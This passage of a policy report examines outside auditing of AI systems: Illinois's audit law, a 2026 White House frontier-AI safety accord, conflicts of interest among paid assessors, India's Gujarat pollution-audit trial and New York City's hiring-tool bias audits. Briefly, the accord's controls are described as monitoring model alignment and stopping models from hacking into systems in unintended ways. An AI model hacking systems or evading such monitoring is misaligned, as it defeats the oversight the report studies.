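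The act sets no date for delivering the first report. Because the audit and framework duties begin on the same day, an auditor hired in January 2028 could judge whether the controls were well designed but would have little history from which to judge whether staff followed them.

#### Penalties

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, publish the report or follow the company's own framework. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

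The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit duty covers. Brundage and colleagues expect the cheapest AAL-2 audit to cost about the same, so a developer that cared only about money might save nothing by complying in the first year. But several failures could lead to several penalties, and a large developer would probably worry more about customers' reactions to a lawsuit than about the penalties.

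Under the act, Illinois can also let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own if those rules come to require equivalent audits and incident reporting.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

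The accord describes "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
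3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles the three lines model, but the accord calls only for the company to "empower" the internal team. It doesn't say the team should report to anyone other than the executives who want to release the AI model.

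Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording that calls for an outside auditor to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This covers operating effectiveness but not design effectiveness. If a developer intends to review one in every million suspicious conversations and does so, the control operates as intended but is nearly useless. A good auditor would point this out, but the quoted wording doesn't require it.

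#### Who qualifies as an auditor

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it business, but her description of the gap is accurate.

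The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. The accord is too short to have settled questions that professional bodies have argued about for years. But the companies that will hire the auditors will also discuss the standards, and they have an interest in keeping those standards easy to meet.

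Independence from the developers may not be enough to make an evaluator widely trusted. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Such ties could bias an evaluator towards finding danger, much as fees from a developer could bias it the other way. But excluding everyone with a prior view on AI risk would probably rule out many of the people who know how to test for it. If evaluators disclosed their ties and published their methods, readers could at least judge the work.

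#### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these commitments and notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The commitments remain nonbinding, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

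Awkwardly, the dates mean a company could hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards it will be audited against. The auditor could use that month to point out which draft standards are too vague to test, but shouldn't help write them.

Four weeks is also very little time to choose an auditor and agree on access to a developer's most sensitive systems. A company in a hurry might choose a firm it already uses, or agree to a narrow test of one model. Either would meet the deadline, since the company has only committed to hiring someone.

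The task force could ask each company to publish the auditor's name, the scope and a date for the first report, while leaving the finishing date open. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to take months, and a fixed finishing date might encourage auditors to skip difficult questions. But with no date at all, a developer could delay access indefinitely without breaking its promise.

### Who would check the auditors

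Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for the United States, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. This non-profit body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and specialisms, so that a team qualified to test for biological risks wouldn't automatically be qualified to assess computer security.

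Under the proposal, private firms and non-profits would do most of the audits. The rationale is that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that leaving all the checking to them would concentrate too much power. Critics of private auditing can point to the two government institutes, which have already found faults that developers fixed. A government tester also doesn't need a developer's repeat business. The proposal partly addresses this criticism by having public authorities set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors. Neither Illinois's act nor the White House accord creates a body to do that.

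Other recommendations aim to increase the demand for and supply of audits. Governments could require audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and require developers to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Lawmakers could also protect auditors and researchers from legal action over good-faith testing that follows established practices. Without that protection, an evaluator who tries to break a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use, and the developer can decide whether to object after seeing the results.

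## Who pays the assessor, and whether assurance works

The retailer chooses and pays its own assessor, as most clients do. Its insurer relies on the result but has no say in the contract, so the assessor has more reason to please the retailer than the insurer. All the retailer's figures below are invented.

### Four threats to independence

An assessor who helped design a control will find it hard to report that the control fails. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates an AI developer's safety controls after helping design them. At the retailer, the assessor might be the firm that suggested sending photograph-based refunds to supervisors. If supervisors catch only 40% of the doctored photographs, the firm has to criticise its own advice. It would have this problem even if somebody else paid for the test.

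Fear of losing the client is a separate problem. Suppose the assessor makes a profit of £3,000 a year from testing the refund agent, and its consulting arm makes another £16,000 a year from advising the retailer. An unfavourable report then puts £19,000 a year at risk. If a test of 3,000 conversations supports the retailer's claim only when it finds no more than eight improper refunds, the assessor can change the conclusion without lying, by judging one borderline refund generously.

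Credit ratings provide some evidence that this kind of pressure matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

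A client can also shop for a lenient assessor by asking several firms how they would treat borderline cases. This can work even if every firm is honest. Suppose each of five firms has a 20% chance of wrongly passing the agent, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The retailer can then hire that firm without the insurer learning about the other four.

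An assessment can be narrow in scope even when the assessor isn't lenient. One firm might quote £15,000 to test a retailer's AI agent on the website and in the messaging app, while another quotes £9,000 for the website alone. If the retailer takes the cheaper quote, nobody tests the agent in the app, even though everyone has followed the rules.

### What the remedies cost

The table gives rough costs for the £15,000 test. They are illustrations, because published figures are scarce.

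| Remedy | Cost | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of fees and other business | A few hours of paperwork | The conflict itself |
| Rotation to a new firm every three years | £5,000 each time for the newcomer to learn the system | The newcomer also wants to keep the client for three years |
| Cooling-off period before staff move between client and assessor | Scarce specialists become harder to hire | Fees paid to the firm |
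| Random assignment by an outside body | Staff to run the scheme; some poor matches | Secret payments; earlier advice by the assigned firm |
| Payment from a pool funded by clients | About £750 in administration, and someone has to set the fee | Shopping, if clients still choose the assessor |
| Outside quality review that repeats one test in five | £3,000 per test on average | Faults that both teams miss |
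| Liability to readers who lose money | £1,500 in insurance; small firms may leave the market | Losses too small to sue over |

Disclosure is the cheapest option, but an insurer that learns about the £16,000 of consulting profit still can't tell whether it affected the result. The insurer could insist on a different assessor if it reads the disclosure in time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Standard terms could also set a minimum scope, which would rule out the £9,000 quote. However, they would be less flexible, because the same terms would have to suit both a chatbot and a tool that reads X-rays.

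Outside review works best when assessors face consequences for bad reports. If leniency protects £19,000 of an assessor's profit, and reviewers repeat one test in five and always catch a false pass, the penalty must exceed £95,000 (£19,000 ÷ 0.2) to make leniency unprofitable. If they repeat only one in 20, it must exceed £380,000. A small testing firm couldn't pay that, though losing its accreditation might hurt it just as much.

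Liability lets the insurer recover its money, but only after a loss and only if it can prove that the assessor was careless. A customer wrongly refused £30 is unlikely to sue anyone. Assessors may also respond to the risk of being sued by writing vaguer conclusions.

Clients eventually pay for most of these remedies. Desai warns that smaller developers will go without assurance if it becomes too expensive for them.

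### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such remedies work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, those with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

The system already had some of the safeguards in the table, but they didn't work well. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. An auditor who charged the lower price probably hadn't taken all the measurements.

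Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants, and randomly put about half under a new arrangement with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
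- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took surprise readings at a sample of these plants to see how honestly their auditors were reporting.

The ordinary auditors weren't very honest. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

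The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Auditors under the new arrangement still reported too many plants as just below the particle limit, which suggests that some false reporting continued.

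About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell clearly, but the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

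The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that each part depends on the others. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, for example, one with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

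The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was 88% more than the roughly 24,000 that the other plants reported paying, and the repeat measurements cost extra. Much of the increase covered the cost of doing the work.

### What carries over to AI

AI assessors have the same conflict of interest, and the finding about firms that worked under both arrangements probably applies best to them. It suggests that certifying good assessors, as Britain plans to do, won't be enough if their clients can still replace them. Gujarat's experience with its older safeguards is also a reason not to rely on rotation and disqualification alone.

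Some AI claims could be easier to recheck than a plant's emissions, which may change before the engineers arrive. A second assessor can rescore the same 3,000 saved conversations. Adversarial tests are harder to recheck because a second team would try different attacks, so a different result wouldn't show that the first team had been careless or dishonest.

Assessors can be paid for accuracy only if there is a reliable answer to check theirs against. Pollution auditors and the engineers who checked them used the same equipment and procedures, and the law set a limit. An assessor judging whether a developer's safety culture is adequate has no instrument to measure it with and no set limit to compare it to.

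Random assignment needs a pool of assessors who can do each other's jobs. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Far fewer assessors would be available for a frontier developer, and some would lack the expertise for a particular risk. A flat fee would also be hard to set, because testing a refund agent might cost £15,000 and auditing a frontier developer more than $1 million.

Honest reports may do little to improve AI systems if nobody acts on them. In Gujarat, the plants had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about 10% of them at least once in the year before the trial. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

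### What New York City's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

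The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

### Few employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant might. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates. The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about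 shops and warehouses.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

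Some employers seem to have paid for audits and kept them private. Several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had declined to post audits of tools the law covered. Publishing a low ratio can help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year.

This may explain why the published results looked so good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the usual warning level. But auditors in the related study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the students began their search, and Wright and colleagues couldn't establish why.

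### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

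The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

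The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about auditors' independence. Reviewing only these companies could not identify employers that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law gave the department power to investigate proactively, though Wright and colleagues had thought it did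 not.

The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. That advice covers all of the department's work and isn't evidence of more action on hiring tools. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

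### Flaws in the audits themselves

Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, and a wider definition would cover more tools, but neither would make the audits more informative. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found serious weaknesses even in those that followed the rules.

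Some auditors used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little data from real applicants. In some cases, they filled in applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit can't show how the tool treats anyone.

Other audits pooled data from several employers that used the same tool. Employers set different pass marks, so a tool that treats groups evenly at one company may not do so at another. An employer can post a pooled audit containing little or none of its own data, and readers often can't tell when this is the case.

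Missing data caused the most trouble. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so the impact ratio is 0.90, which is high enough to raise little concern. But suppose another 50 applicants didn't give their race. If they all belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them, that group's rate would be 45/150 = 0.30 and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

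When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the unlikely worst case. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

About 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that only 2.3% of individual ratios were low (nine in 386), but each audit contains many ratios. At that rate, an audit with 30 ratios would have about a 50% chance of at least one low ratio (assuming the ratios are independent, which they aren't quite).

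Some companies made claims that their audits couldn't support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An audit firm gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm gave a "fail".

The rules leave auditors a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the auditor decides how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Because the employer chooses the auditor, it can pick one who uses this freedom in the employer's favor. The same freedom would be useful to a careful auditor chosen by someone else.

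The law created a market for these audits and made public some information that employers would otherwise have kept private. But Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination, because they don't know which employers use the tools or what the unpublished audits found.

### SOC 2 reports from templates

SOC 2 examinations follow far older professional rules than bias audits do, but their quality also varies. Compliance software now collects much of the evidence and supplies standard wording. This saves time on routine work, but it also makes it easy for an accountant to use the same risk assessment and tests for every client.

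The AICPA's Peer Review Board, which oversees accountants' reviews of each other's firms, has issued guidance on reviewing SOC 2 engagements. According to a summary by CertPro, a compliance firm, reviewers should look at several SOC 2 engagements when a firm does many of them, and check whether the accountants adapted their tests to each client's risks. The AICPA also planned to increase its oversight of these reviews from 1 June 2026.

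Comparing several reports is sensible because a copied report can look fine on its own. Suppose that, in two vendors' reports, the auditor claims to have sampled 25 software changes and found no exceptions. If one vendor made only nine changes that year, the auditor can't have done the test as described. A buyer who knows how often the vendor updates its product could spot this without accounting training.

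Identical wording doesn't prove that anyone made up results, since two honest auditors can run the same test. A reviewer has to ask for the working papers and find the 25 changes. The Gujarat trial suggests also checking whether the fee could have paid for the work. If a proper examination takes 100 hours and the accountant charged for 10, the reviewer should start with that report.

Peer review has a conflict of interest of its own, because accountants are judging other accountants. It also happens after customers have relied on the reports. The guidance will help most if the AICPA publishes how many substandard engagements the reviewers find and what happens to the firms.

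### Does assurance make AI systems safer?

No published study shows that AI systems with outside assurance fail less often than similar systems without it. The existing evidence is indirect. Government testers have found faults in frontier models that developers then fixed, and preparing for an outside investigation led Anthropic to find another security incident. These cases show that assessors can find real problems, but not how many they miss or whether the developers' own staff would have found the same problems with the same time and money.

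Most other studies did not measure whether assurance works. Neither the Carnegie Mellon trials nor Singapore's pilot collected data on how well the systems performed. Comparing companies that buy assurance with those that don't would be misleading, because careful companies are probably more likely to buy it.

A trial like Gujarat's could answer the question for ordinary products. An insurer could recruit retailers that use refund agents and randomly offer half of them an outside assessment by an assessor the retailer didn't choose. Six months later, a different team would count improper refunds and wrongful refusals at every retailer, without knowing which had been offered an assessment.

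The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose retailers without assurance average 0.8 improper refunds per 100 conversations, and the insurer wants to detect a fall to 0.6. Rates differ between retailers with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the team scores 2,000 random conversations per retailer, sampling error adds a standard deviation of about 0.2, which brings the total variance to 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

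n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.40 / 0.2² ≈ 157

That makes 314 retailers. At £15,000 each, the 157 assessments would cost about £2.4 million, before the cost of counting the results. A third group of 157 could receive the same £15,000 for extra testing by their own engineers. If that group improved just as much, the insurer would learn that testing improves safety whether or not an outside assessor does it. The assessor's report might still be worth buying because the insurer can believe it.

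Frontier developers are too few for such a trial, and the worst harms are too rare to count. Researchers could still test whether auditors find known faults. A developer could plant 20 in test systems and records, such as a disabled safeguard, a missing approval or an unreported training run, and invite several audit teams to look for them. If a team paid by the developer reported 8 and an equally skilled team paid from a pool reported 15, that would be a reason to change who pays.
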